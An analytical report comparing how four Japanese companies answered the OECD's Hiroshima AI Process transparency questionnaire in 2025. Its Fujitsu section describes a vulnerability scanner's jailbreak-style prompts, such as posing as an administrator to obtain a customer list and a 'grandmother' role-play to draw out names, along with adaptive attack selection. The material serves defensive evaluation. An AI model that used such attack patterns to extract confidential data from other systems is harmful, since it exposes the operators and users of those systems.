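# How Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI and SoftBank reported on AI risk under the Hiroshima AI Process in 2025

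## What the companies were asked and who checks the answers

In April 2025 four large Japanese companies, Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI and SoftBank Corp., published answers to a questionnaire on how they manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The questionnaire comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum. The OECD uses it to monitor a voluntary code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed in 2023. It publishes companies' answers without checking them.

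### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

In May 2023, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) and to discuss generative AI there by the end of the year. The relevant passage of their communiqué, reproduced in a slide deck by Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2025), lists copyright, transparency and disinformation among the suggested topics.

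The Hiroshima AI Process produced two texts in 2023, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. The G7 (2023) welcomed both in a leaders' statement and promised to keep them under review. The 2025 reports are based on the second text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. This Code of Conduct is voluntary guidance for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models (large models that can serve as the base for many different applications).

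*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) prints the 11 actions of the Hiroshima AI Process in full. Developers should look for risks before release, and for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards. They should report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose their risk management policies. The remaining actions cover security, ways of identifying AI-made content, safety research, projects on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

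A year later, under Italy's presidency and in line with the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of tracking whether organisations that choose to follow the Code actually apply it. The OECD then tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). NEC helped to shape the final version of the questions it later answered, as did NTT, Microsoft, OpenAI and others listed in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). The list does not include Fujitsu, KDDI or SoftBank Corp. The OECD opened the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025, as it announced in *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*.

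### Seven parts, 39 questions

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has seven parts, each tied to particular actions of the Code.

| Part | Questions | Actions of the Code | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Classifying risks, testing, outside experts, reports from third parties |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Countermeasures, biased data, copyright, privacy, protection of models from theft |
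| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Public documentation of abilities and limits, sources of training data |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Internal rules, staff training, recording and sharing incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, labels and watermarks |
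| 6. Research and investment on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Safety research, work on provenance, environmental and social harms |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Benefits of AI, digital literacy, UN development goals |

The figure of 39 refers to lettered boxes, many of which contain more than one question. In 1e, the OECD asks whether the company uses risk metrics, whether a wide range of people can report vulnerabilities and incidents to it, and whether it offers incentives for responsible reporting, such as a bug bounty (a cash reward for finding a flaw). Question 2g has five numbered sub-questions on security. Only 1d, on using incident reports to spot risks, takes a plain yes or no. The rest take free text, so a box can look complete even if the company has answered only half of it.

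A few questions are important for comparing the four companies. In question 1a, the OECD asks how the company defines or classifies AI risks, such as "unreasonable risks". A specific answer would show which uses of AI the company refuses and which it scrutinizes more closely.

Question 1c concerns the decision to release a system. The OECD asks companies to describe the tests they use to judge a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". It gives the example of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully. An informative reply would include what the testers tried and what happens to a system that does badly.

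In question 4f, the OECD asks whether the company shares information about incidents with relevant others, "as appropriate". It then asks, "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?" A supplier that tells only the affected customer could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

A company can answer all 39 questions without giving a test result. The closest is question 3a, where the OECD asks which kinds of results the company includes in its public documentation, and the company can answer by naming the kinds. Many of the people who filled in the form told Ema and colleagues that the intent of some questions was unclear. The OECD (2026) has since launched a streamlined version 2.0, but the four reports of April 2025 use the original form.

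### The terms of publication

Participation is voluntary, and companies largely decide the form of their reports. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from two Washington policy institutes, note that the OECD set no page limit or fixed format. They list 18 pages for NEC, 17 each for Fujitsu and KDDI, and 15 for SoftBank Corp. Across all companies, the reports range from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60. These counts slightly overstate how much each company wrote, because the OECD prints its own questions in full above the answers.

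The choice of scope matters more. Ema and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a company can report: a specific model, a service, or the whole organisation with its policies and committees. They advise companies to state the level at the start, but companies are not required to. A customer may read an accurate answer about the whole organisation and still not know how the language model on offer performed in testing.

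The OECD publishes responses in full and does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them beforehand, according to the terms on the 2026 version of its site. The rule already applied in the first cycle. In July 2025, Ema and colleagues noted the OECD's explicit statement that it does not assess the content of responses. The company alone is responsible for accuracy. At the end of the original form, it ticks a box to confirm that the information is "accurate and truthful", to the best of its knowledge, at the time of submission. The OECD does not ask for an outside audit.

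Participants are listed on the site and receive recognition under a "HAIP Brand". The OECD states that this does not endorse their practices or AI systems, or certify that they comply with the Code.

The only checking takes place inside the companies. In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, Koichi Takagi of KDDI writes that the company fed the questionnaire to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources "within seconds". Staff then checked the text by hand, and KDDI consulted the departments concerned and obtained executive approval before submitting. Drafting from public sources is a sensible way to avoid leaking secrets, but it also suggests that much of KDDI's report restates what the company had already made public. Kenji Urano writes in the same handbook that an AI Governance Promotion Office led the work at SoftBank Corp., where the relevant departments prepared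 and reviewed the submission together.

The OECD's current terms require companies to leave out anything confidential or proprietary. A gap in a report can therefore mean that a company does not do something, or that it does but prefers not to disclose it. Readers cannot tell which unless the company says so.

The OECD expects companies to update their reports every year, and Ema and colleagues warn that it may remove a report that goes longer without an update. When they wrote in November 2025, updating a report also removed the earlier version from public view. The OECD now lists the 2025 reports alongside those from 2026, so readers can still see what the four companies wrote in April 2025.

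### The four companies

Fujitsu and NEC sell information technology to businesses and public bodies. Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's customers as mainly "companies and administrative organizations" and says it gives them information about data, models and risks while agreeing a contract. NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's business as "basically B2B" (business to business). In their answers on transparency, both companies tend to treat disclosure as something they owe a client, while the Code of Conduct calls for public reporting.

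KDDI and SoftBank Corp. are telecoms operators with tens of millions of ordinary subscribers, and each has a subsidiary that builds AI models. KDDI's is ELYZA, a start-up it took control of in 2024. In KDDI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answers on harmful training data and copyright are largely about ELYZA's practices, while those on governance and security are about KDDI itself. A rule described for one company may therefore not apply to the other.

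SB Intuitions builds SoftBank Corp.'s AI models. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, is also a SoftBank Corp. vice president, according to Thomson StreetEvents' *SoftBank Corp ESG Briefing Transcript* (2025). When the OECD asked where training data comes from, SoftBank Corp. replied in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it discloses part of its safety evaluation data, and linked to a post on the SB Intuitions blog.

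SoftBank Corp., the telecoms operator, is easy to confuse with its parent, SoftBank Group Corp., an investment company far better known outside Japan. The parent did not file a report in the first cycle. According to SoftBank Group's *Responsible AI* page, the parent has had a working group on AI governance since April 2024, has separate guidelines for developers, providers and business users of AI, and assesses group companies every year. The page lists SoftBank Corp. as one of those companies, with its own ethics committee and risk-based review process. SoftBank Corp.'s April 2025 report is evidence only about the operator and its subsidiaries, not about the parent's investments or its stated aim of building artificial superintelligence.

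### The February pledge and the April reports

When it launched the framework, the OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had pledged to complete it: Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI, SoftBank, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and Salesforce. The OECD invited first reports by 15 April 2025 and accepted later ones on a rolling basis. All except Amazon appear in the first batch, which the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Amazon's report followed on 31 October, so all 13 companies fulfilled their pledge, a good record for a voluntary scheme.

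The exact dates are less reliable. On the current site, NEC's report is dated 14 April, SoftBank Corp.'s 16 April, KDDI's 18 April and Fujitsu's 22 April. These are publication dates, so the last three companies did not necessarily miss the deadline. The dates also vary between pages. The same KDDI text is dated 22 April on the OECD's old site, KDDI (2025), and the current site's own index lists NEC's report under 15 April. Ema and colleagues list the companies they interviewed in order of submission, with KDDI first and SoftBank Corp. second, ahead of Preferred Networks, whose page is dated 11 April. If that order is right, KDDI and SoftBank Corp. both met the deadline. The dates don't show whether Fujitsu, tenth of the 11 companies on that list, also met it.

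Totals for the first cycle differ as well, mostly because people counted at different times. The first batch held 19 reports. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates their publication to April, while Bogen and colleagues put it at the beginning of May. The OECD's announcement lists 20 names, but Rakuten appears twice. The Canadian company TELUS Digital added the 20th report on 28 May, and the OECD analysed these 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?* in September 2025. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA had brought the total to 24 by 18 November, which is the number Bogen and colleagues worked with. The Indian firm Infosys became the 25th on 29 December, and the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group.

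On its overview page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD mistakenly describes the September 2025 analysis as covering 25 reports, five more than existed when the analysis came out. The 20 organisations in the 2024 pilot are a different group, and their trial answers are not included in any of these totals.

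## Fujitsu's report, read question by question

Fujitsu's April 2025 report is specific about the tools and checks the company applies to AI projects, but says much less about its own AI models. Fujitsu filled in all 39 answer boxes but left the optional comment box empty in every part. Momoko Hosono, who works in external affairs at Fujitsu, gathered the answers from the research, ethics, quality and security departments and from offices abroad. At a Tokyo event in November 2025, she called the result highly transparent, according to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026). That description fits some answers on internal procedure, but not the report as a whole.

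### Sorting risks by kind

Asked how it classifies AI risks, Fujitsu cites its "AI Ethics Risk Comprehension Technology", software that follows the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines come from an expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018 and that included Fujitsu.

According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *Fujitsu AI Ethics Impact Assessment*, the software examines each interaction in a planned use of AI, identifies which ethical requirements apply, and lists possible risks in a table. It starts from the seven requirements in the guidelines, such as privacy and human oversight, which Fujitsu has divided into more than a hundred sub-categories.

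This method is detailed, but it sorts risks by subject, not severity, and Fujitsu doesn't say which risks it would call "unreasonable". Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA, another Japanese participant, said at the Tokyo event that the term's intent was unclear. Fujitsu comes closest to setting a limit in its answer on staff training, where it mentions telling employees which uses of AI the EU's AI Act prohibits. On its current AI ethics page, Fujitsu commits to discontinuing any system that the Act would ban.

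### What the scanner and the guardrail do

In answer to question 1c, on how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development, Fujitsu names two tools it developed with Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The LLM Vulnerability Scanner attacks a large language model (LLM) to find its weaknesses. The LLM Guardrail blocks attacks on a model in use.

Omer Hofman, one of the researchers, describes a scan in Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025). The user picks a model, either a well-known one such as GPT-4o or one built in-house. The scanner sends it prompts designed to make it misbehave, then reports the share that succeeded and how serious the failures were. Some prompts are crude, such as posing as an administrator and demanding the customer list, while others look innocent, such as having the model play a grandmother who reads out British names to help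 the user get to sleep. Those names are harmless, but a similar trick might draw out confidential ones. The scanner also chooses its attack according to the model's replies, as Fujitsu (2024) explained when it announced the tools.

According to Fujitsu's *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails*, when a scan finds a weakness, the software generates a rule against it, and the guardrail applies that rule to incoming prompts. The guardrail works from outside the model and leaves it unchanged, as the Fujitsu research director Hisashi Kojima (2025) notes in *生成AI時代の新たなリスクに対応する“AIトラストとセキュリティ”技術*, a set of slides on AI trust and security. Fujitsu can therefore protect models it did not build, but an attacker can still exploit the weakness by finding a wording that the rules miss.

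Fujitsu presents the guardrail as one of its tests, but the company's technical pages describe it as a defence for systems already in operation, so only the scanner clearly fits the question.

### What the figure of 7,700 counts

Fujitsu writes that the scanner "addresses more than 7,700" vulnerabilities. The press release Fujitsu links to as support says "over 3,500" because it dates from December 2024. The 7,700 figure appears on the technical page and in Kojima's slides, which add that the total includes Fujitsu's own methods.

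"Vulnerabilities" is misleading here, because in ordinary software the word means particular flaws that someone can fix. Hofman refers to "over 7,000 malicious prompts and 25 attack types", and a promotional TechRepublic article for the scanner refers to 7,700 "attack vectors" across the same 25 types. Fujitsu is most likely counting individual attack prompts, about 300 for each type on average. The figure measures the size of the test, not what the test found. It has since passed 9,000, according to Fujitsu's *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026).

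A long list of prompts is useful only if the scanner can tell which ones worked, and Fujitsu's own researchers have shown how hard that is. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran four open-source scanners against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts. They then labelled more than a thousand of the replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. Garak, which had the widest variety of attacks of the four, had the highest error rate, misjudging 37% of attacks. The researchers did not test Fujitsu's scanner. Its error rate could be much lower, but Fujitsu does not give one in its report.

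It also doesn't give a pass mark, a result, or an account of what happens to a model that does badly. Fujitsu has published this kind of result for other companies' models. Kojima's slides summarise a scan of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, which resisted most prompt attacks well but had very weak defences against requests for malware and phishing emails. TechRepublic reports a comparison of DeepSeek R1 with GPT-4o and three smaller models.

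Fujitsu's *Automating Security Operations with AI* lists Takane, Fujitsu's own language model, among the services that the security technology protects. The April 2025 report does not mention Takane, so readers cannot tell whether Fujitsu scanned the model before release or how it scored.

### One project's path through the checks

Fujitsu treats AI risks as a matter of quality. Its Global Quality Guideline covers every system, service and piece of software it supplies, and a Chief Quality Officer oversees efforts to prevent serious incidents from recurring. Within this quality process, a project must pass the AI Ethics Check to go ahead, and Fujitsu uses the AI Risk Assessment to look for problems with quality, security and ethics.

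Fujitsu writes that it reviews all AI deals while still negotiating them. In the AI Ethics Check, staff from the technology, business development, human rights and legal departments examine the proposal together. If they find a risk that the project cannot mitigate, Fujitsu rejects the project, according to its AI ethics page.

For the AI Risk Assessment, Fujitsu uses a European checklist for trustworthy AI and published guidelines on the quality and security of machine learning. The project team must agree with the bank on who holds which intellectual property rights and who is responsible for personal data. It must also analyse whether an attacker could extract the training data. A loan system might treat some applicants unfairly, so Fujitsu would recommend its "AI Ethics for Fairness" tool, which checks models and datasets for bias. The bank could run the tool on its own data in a separate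 environment on Kozuchi, Fujitsu's AI platform.

This is the most informative part of the report. A customer could use it to ask Fujitsu for the record of each step. Fujitsu "instructs" teams to deal with intellectual property and personal data but only recommends the fairness tool. It does not say how many projects it has reviewed, changed or rejected, so it is hard to know whether the AI Ethics Check ever stops a project. Fujitsu could publish these totals without revealing anything about any customer.

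Fujitsu wrote in April 2025 that it had deployed both checks in Japan. Its current page describes an "AI Ethics Leader" in each region and a separate AI Ethics Check run by each region, with room for cultural differences and local business practices, so a customer in Europe should ask which version applies.

Above the project level, Fujitsu has an external committee on AI ethics. AI researcher Junichi Tsujii chairs it, and the other five members include a law professor, a journalist and an ecologist. They meet twice a year with the chief executive and the chairman, and the board receives a summary. Fujitsu has published their recommendations in a white paper, which it updated in March 2026. Fujitsu describes no role for the committee in approving individual projects.

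Fujitsu also requires a review of security measures at least once a year, for both AI and other information systems. This is one of the few answers that give a definite interval. A year is a long time in this field, since the scanner's list of attacks more than doubled in the four months before the report. Fujitsu partly makes up for the long interval by matching new vulnerability reports against a database of its systems and tracking each fix with a ticket.

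### What customers learn and the public does not

In reply to question 3a, on public documentation, Fujitsu lists what it tells customers under contract, including the type, size and collection method of the training data, the model's accuracy, an evaluation of its vulnerabilities, possible ethical problems, and the person responsible for the system. A customer who received all of this would know far more than the OECD's readers do. But Fujitsu provides it "according to the customer's required level", so customers who ask for less may not receive all of it.

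Fujitsu takes the same approach to sources of training data. It records what data it used and how it collected them, and discloses this "as needed" within the contract. As for telling users that they are dealing with AI, Fujitsu again says it explains this to customers.

Fujitsu is more open about incidents. It says it reports to government authorities where necessary and publishes information, including its responses to incidents, on its website. However, the links lead to its general policies on product and information security, and it gives no example involving AI.

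Fujitsu's plainest answer is about content provenance, meaning labels, watermarks and other ways of showing that AI made something. It says, "Currently, Fujitsu is not using these." Most of the answer is about disinformation. Fujitsu leads a Japanese consortium that is building a platform to detect fake text, images, audio and video and to check them against surrounding evidence. The work has government funding and may prove valuable, but helping people judge material from unknown sources is a different problem from labelling Fujitsu's own output so that they don't have to guess whether AI made it. On its current AI ethics page, Fujitsu promises to "clearly identify AI-generated content" but doesn't explain how.

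### Questions that Fujitsu answered with something else

Elsewhere, the gaps are harder to notice because Fujitsu filled the box with accurate but different information.

| Question | What the OECD asked | What Fujitsu wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| 1e | Risk metrics and their caveats | Rules requiring employees to report incidents |
| 1e | Incentive programmes for reporting flaws | Its openness to reports from outside security researchers |
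| 1h | Work with other sectors on systemic risks | Cooperation between its own divisions |
| 2g | Protection of unreleased model weights | Access controls and encryption for confidential information in general |
| 3c | Privacy policies on user prompts and AI outputs | Its general system for managing information |
| 6d | Reducing social and environmental harm from AI | Using digital models of society to plan cities and track epidemics |

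The answer on model weights matters most for security. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Fujitsu never mentions weights, so readers have to assume that its general rules cover them, as they may well do. Under those rules, the company classifies confidential information by importance, develops AI on a secure internal platform, and monitors staff with privileged access for suspicious behaviour.

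### How far selling to businesses explains the gaps

A serious argument for Fujitsu's approach is that a supplier that adapts each system to a client cannot describe every system in one public document, and the client knows best how it will use its own. Test results for the bank's loan model would mean little to outsiders and might expose the bank. On this view, a business-to-business supplier should disclose mainly to its customers, who can demand more detail than any public report contains and can hold the supplier to its contract.

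This explains why Fujitsu does not publish results for bespoke systems, but not why it is silent about Takane, a named product that it advertises. A public summary of the model's tests would help a company decide whether to approach Fujitsu.

Other companies with business customers publish such information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, found that companies focused on business customers scored above average. IBM scored 95 out of 100, which shows that a company can serve businesses and be open with the public. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs each submitted a report on a named model (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). However, only four of the 13 companies in the index were business-to-business suppliers, and Fujitsu was not among the 13 (Stanford CRFM,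 *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

The argument is even weaker for the incentive programme. An independent researcher who finds a flaw in a Fujitsu product is not a customer, so they cannot learn from a contract whether Fujitsu pays for reports. Fujitsu could have answered with a plain "no", as it did for content provenance.

Secrecy is a better explanation than the type of customer for why Fujitsu didn't confirm that its access controls cover model weights. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, but Fujitsu could have confirmed this much without helping a thief, and business customers would have wanted to know.

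Contracts also leave out people who are affected by a system but did not buy it. Fujitsu (2026) announced that in a 2025 trial with a Japanese government agency, Takane sorted public comments into support and opposition and summarised them. Under Fujitsu's approach, the agency would learn about the model's accuracy and biases. The citizens who wrote the comments would depend on the agency to tell them, although they have an interest in whether the model sorted and summarised their comments correctly.

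Hosono said at the Tokyo event in November 2025 that Fujitsu was already working on an update. The OECD lists a second Fujitsu report, for the third quarter of 2026.

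## What NEC, KDDI and SoftBank disclosed, compared on the same questions

NEC, KDDI and SoftBank Corp. answered the same 39 questions as Fujitsu. NEC gave the most detail on security checks, KDDI on the training data of a subsidiary, and SoftBank Corp. on how it ranks risks. All three answered the question on incentive programmes with a plain "no", while Fujitsu left it open.

### NEC: security checks and confidential rules

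NEC looks for risks by following data through a system's life. For a chatbot that answers questions about a client's contracts, this would mean checking what could leak or go wrong when the contracts enter the system, when staff type in questions and when the chatbot answers. NEC adds the results to its company-wide risk list "where and when necessary", and the Chief Risk Officer and other executives take part. The method is sensible, but NEC names no risk categories or levels, so readers can't tell which findings would stop a project.

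NEC says it red-teams models and systems before they leave development. Depending on a system's security level, NEC also requires or recommends that developers scan for vulnerabilities themselves or have an internal team run a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). It doesn't say at which level the recommendation becomes a requirement.

NEC uses "the CVSS value" in its final evaluation before shipment, but doesn't explain the term or say what score would block a release. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a public standard for rating the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, for instance whether they would need a password, and on how much damage they could do to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a server scores close to 10.

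CVSS also suits the software around a model better than the model itself. If a model ranks job applicants unfairly, no attacker is involved, and CVSS has no sensible way to score the problem. NEC handles bias separately, using a bias-detection dataset it built to inspect AI at shipment and guardrails it has introduced to check outputs for bias.

NEC also reports "independent external testing", but it explains that "external" can mean outside the project but inside the company. The testers may be an in-house security team or specialists from another company in the NEC group. It helps that they didn't build the system, but they share an employer or parent company with the people who want to release it. For generative AI, NEC writes that an "external party" carries out security assessments, so a customer has reason to ask who that party is.

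NEC is specific about when it checks security. It checks its internet-facing servers for vulnerabilities every quarter and reviews its security measures at a strategy meeting twice a year. It runs penetration tests when it sets up an environment, and afterwards only when necessary. The quarterly check covers servers, so it might not reveal that a new kind of prompt gets past a model's guardrail.

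NEC keeps its detailed rules on AI governance confidential but publishes its principles on AI and human rights. According to its *AI and Human Rights* page, a Chief Digital Officer is in charge, under a risk committee that the board oversees. When the OECD asked whether NEC discloses its privacy policies on matters such as users' prompts, NEC replied that it shares this information only with the parties concerned. NEC says it reports incidents to the affected customer and that these reports are "Not publicly shared." It gives one example of a rule change, an update to its policy on image generation because the copyright risk was higher than for text.

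Towards the end of its report, NEC gave the same list in response to three OECD questions, about joint projects on AI safety, research to reduce social and environmental risks, and research to increase the benefits of AI. The list has six aims, such as protecting children and avoiding disinformation, with a project under each. One project, a dataset for assessing ethical risks and bias, appears under three of the aims, so the list contains four distinct projects, none of them environmental.

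NEC could have filled in the form differently. According to Tokyo College, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo explained at the November 2025 event that companies may write "not applicable" or describe what they are still considering. NEC was also familiar with the form, having helped to shape it. Its representative, Miho Naganuma, said the company had joined partly because it wanted the design to reflect industry's views.

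### KDDI: a checklist and a subsidiary's data rules

KDDI classifies risks according to how it will use each AI system. It draws on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the EU's AI Act and a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but it doesn't name any risk levels of its own.

KDDI's main tool is a checklist of concrete AI risks, which it uses while planning a system. It refers to this checklist in four answers: on identifying risks, testing, reducing risks, and how test results lead to action.

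The OECD asked KDDI how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development. KDDI answered that internal auditors interview people about their responses to the checklist, and that it consults an advisory board of outside experts on the use of data when needed. It didn't describe any red-teaming. Interviews at the planning stage can expose a bad idea while it is still easy to drop, but they can't reveal how the system will behave because there is no finished system to attack yet.

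KDDI tests systems in an environment isolated from its commercial services, and the checklist gives example test methods for each item. KDDI doesn't say what these tests involve or what counts as failing.

The most concrete practices in the report are those of KDDI's subsidiary ELYZA. It automatically excludes offensive, discriminatory and sexual content from the data it uses, and it removes harmful content by hand, following a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops machine learning benchmarks. The taxonomy is a published list of types of harm, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm, so outsiders can look up what ELYZA means by "harmful", which they can't do with NEC's confidential rulebook.

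On copyright, KDDI says that ELYZA signs licensing agreements and obeys robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner doesn't want automated crawlers to visit. A newspaper can use this file to keep ELYZA from collecting its articles, but a novelist whose book someone has copied onto another site doesn't control that site's file. KDDI doesn't say whether ELYZA uses datasets that others have crawled or, if so, how it checks them.

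KDDI tells the public less about its own AI. Asked about public documentation of what its systems can and cannot do, it links to a service's terms of use. Such terms mostly cover what customers may do and what the company is liable for. Asked about the sources of training data, KDDI writes that it "provides data only when necessary", which doesn't address where the data comes from. It says it shares information about incidents with public institutions and industry associations but doesn't say whether it tells the public.

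KDDI tends to draft from public sources, which may explain some of these gaps. It does publish some safety research through its research subsidiary, which takes part in a national AI security project and shares results on a public website, the AI Security Portal.

### SoftBank Corp.: four levels of risk

SoftBank Corp. classifies AI projects as Prohibited, High, Mid or Low on the basis of two axes. The first combines the EU AI Act's categories with a list of high-risk sectors in Japan (government, finance, energy, transport, telecommunications, broadcasting and healthcare). The second is the company's own criteria, including number of users and revenue. The system is meant to let employees classify projects easily, and a central team reassesses certain risks.

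Suppose SoftBank Corp. planned an assistant that questions patients in an emergency department and suggests who should see a doctor first. The project would almost certainly be rated High. On the first axis, healthcare is on the Japanese list, and the AI Act treats emergency triage as high-risk. On the second, a trial might involve only 200 patients, but the company tells staff to consider future projections, so a plan to sell the assistant to hospitals across Japan would count.

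The team would then go through a checklist while planning and estimate how severe each risk is. Before release, it would arrange a vulnerability assessment and present the project to a meeting of the data, legal, intellectual property and AI ethics departments. Because the level is High, executives would join the review, with advice from lawyers if necessary. Review meetings would continue every few months after release. A tool that summarises staff meetings would probably be Low, so executives would not join its review. A system that the AI Act bans, such as some forms of social scoring, would presumably be Prohibited.

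SoftBank Corp. doesn't explain how it combines the two axes, which matters when one score is high and the other is low. For example, a city might use AI to choose a few dozen families for a welfare visit. Government is a high-risk sector, but the system would have few users and bring in little revenue. If a low score on the second axis can reduce the overall risk level, the company could underrate a system that does serious harm to a few people.

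On testing, SoftBank Corp. says it does not release services that fail its quality standards. Its reference to "projects involving AI red-teaming" suggests that it red-teams some projects but not all. For generative AI, it writes a fixed set of adversarial questions for each category of risk, analyses the model's answers, and uses the weak areas to guide further red-teaming and new training data.

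A fixed set of questions lets developers compare one version of a model with the next. But a model trained on its past failures may learn to handle those questions and still fail when someone phrases the request differently. SoftBank Corp. partly addresses this by also having people attack the model by hand. It doesn't say how many questions it uses or how its models have scored.

Of the four companies, only SoftBank Corp. says that it publishes model cards. These cover the training environment, structure and limitations of its "publicly available models", so a model that it uses only within its own services may not have one. Question 3a lists five kinds of information that a company might make public. SoftBank Corp. names three (safety evaluations, abilities and limits, and other technical documents) and leaves out red-teaming results and assessments of harms such as bias. Its answer doesn't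 name a model or link to a card.

SoftBank Corp. writes, "We have not had any incidents so far." It must be using "incidents" in a narrow sense, since it has tens of millions of subscribers and AI systems often give people wrong answers. It has criteria for judging the impact of an incident but shares them only with staff and executives, so outsiders can't tell what it would have counted. It does undertake to announce any significant incident promptly through press releases and notices to customers.

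Other answers are too short to be useful. SoftBank Corp. replies "We have one" when asked whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and "We use them" when asked whether it uses international standards for managing AI risk.

SoftBank repeats one passage five times almost word for word, explaining that it set up an AI Ethics Committee with outside experts in April 2024 to address issues such as bias and fairness. The passage is relevant to the question on sharing the results of risk evaluations, but much less so to the questions on environmental risks and the UN development goals. The committee looks at "sampled cases", so most projects presumably never reach it. *AI Ethics and Governance*, a page on SoftBank's current website, describes the committee as an advisory board.

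### The four companies side by side

| Question | Fujitsu | NEC | KDDI | SoftBank Corp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | By subject, based on seven ethical requirements | By data flow, with results added to a company-wide list | By use, with reference to Japanese, EU and US frameworks | Four levels, decided on two axes |
| Testing before release | Vulnerability scanner; no results or pass mark | Red-teaming, penetration tests and CVSS scores; no pass mark | Auditors' interviews and an advisory board; tests not described | Quality standards that can block release; red-teaming on some projects |
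| Incentive programme | Not answered | No | No | No |
| Frequency of security review | At least once a year | Twice a year; internet-facing servers every quarter | At least once a year | "Regularly", and at once if urgent |
| Public model documentation | None described; details go to customers | Principles and policies only | Terms of use for public services | Model cards for publicly available models |
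| Public incident reporting | Says it publishes on its website; no AI example | No | Shares with public bodies and industry; no answer on the public | Nothing to report; promises to announce significant incidents |
| Content provenance | Not in use | Assumes customers have been told in advance | In research, not deployed | In research |

A company's type of customer explains less of this than one might expect. SoftBank Corp. does better than Fujitsu and NEC on model documentation, but KDDI does not. If selling to businesses were the main reason for saying little in public, both telecoms operators should have published much more than the other two companies.

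The operators' consumers also have the most need to know when they are dealing with AI. SoftBank Corp. says its internal guidelines "make it a principle" to explain this to users, which leaves room for exceptions. KDDI cites its accountability principle, which includes disclosing the use of AI. Neither company describes what a subscriber would see on screen.

None of the four reported using labels or watermarks in April 2025. KDDI was researching watermarks that identify the source of an image, and SoftBank Corp. was studying ways to identify AI-made content, together with other companies and universities. Asked about standards for content provenance, NEC named OWASP, a group known for its software security guidance. C2PA is a more relevant body. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, explains that C2PA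 is an industry coalition that sets technical standards for proving where digital content came from. NEC, KDDI and SoftBank Corp. don't mention it in their answers on provenance.

### Who reported again in 2026

On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list included new reports from Fujitsu, KDDI (for the second quarter of the year) and NEC (for the third). Of the nine Japanese companies that reported in 2025, six had reported again, while SoftBank Corp., Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not.

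The OECD gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date for all 31 reports from those two quarters, so the date is weak evidence of when each company finished its answers. According to the Japanese ministry's guide, version 2.0 keeps the seven parts but changes some of the questions and mixes multiple choice with free text, so comparing the two years takes some care. A company that ticks a box for something it didn't mention in 2025 may have adopted a new practice, or it may be reporting an existing one because the form listed it.

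SoftBank Corp.'s April 2025 report was still on the list 19 months after publication. The company has not broken any binding rule. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the yearly update as a request in its outline of the scheme, *国際行動規範の「報告枠組み」について*, and the OECD cannot require it.

The gap is still awkward for SoftBank, because its representative at the Tokyo event, Shinichi Kudo, called the Hiroshima AI Process indispensable to the healthy adoption of AI. SoftBank also continues to cite its participation on its website, where it promises "highly transparent disclosure" through the reports it submits.

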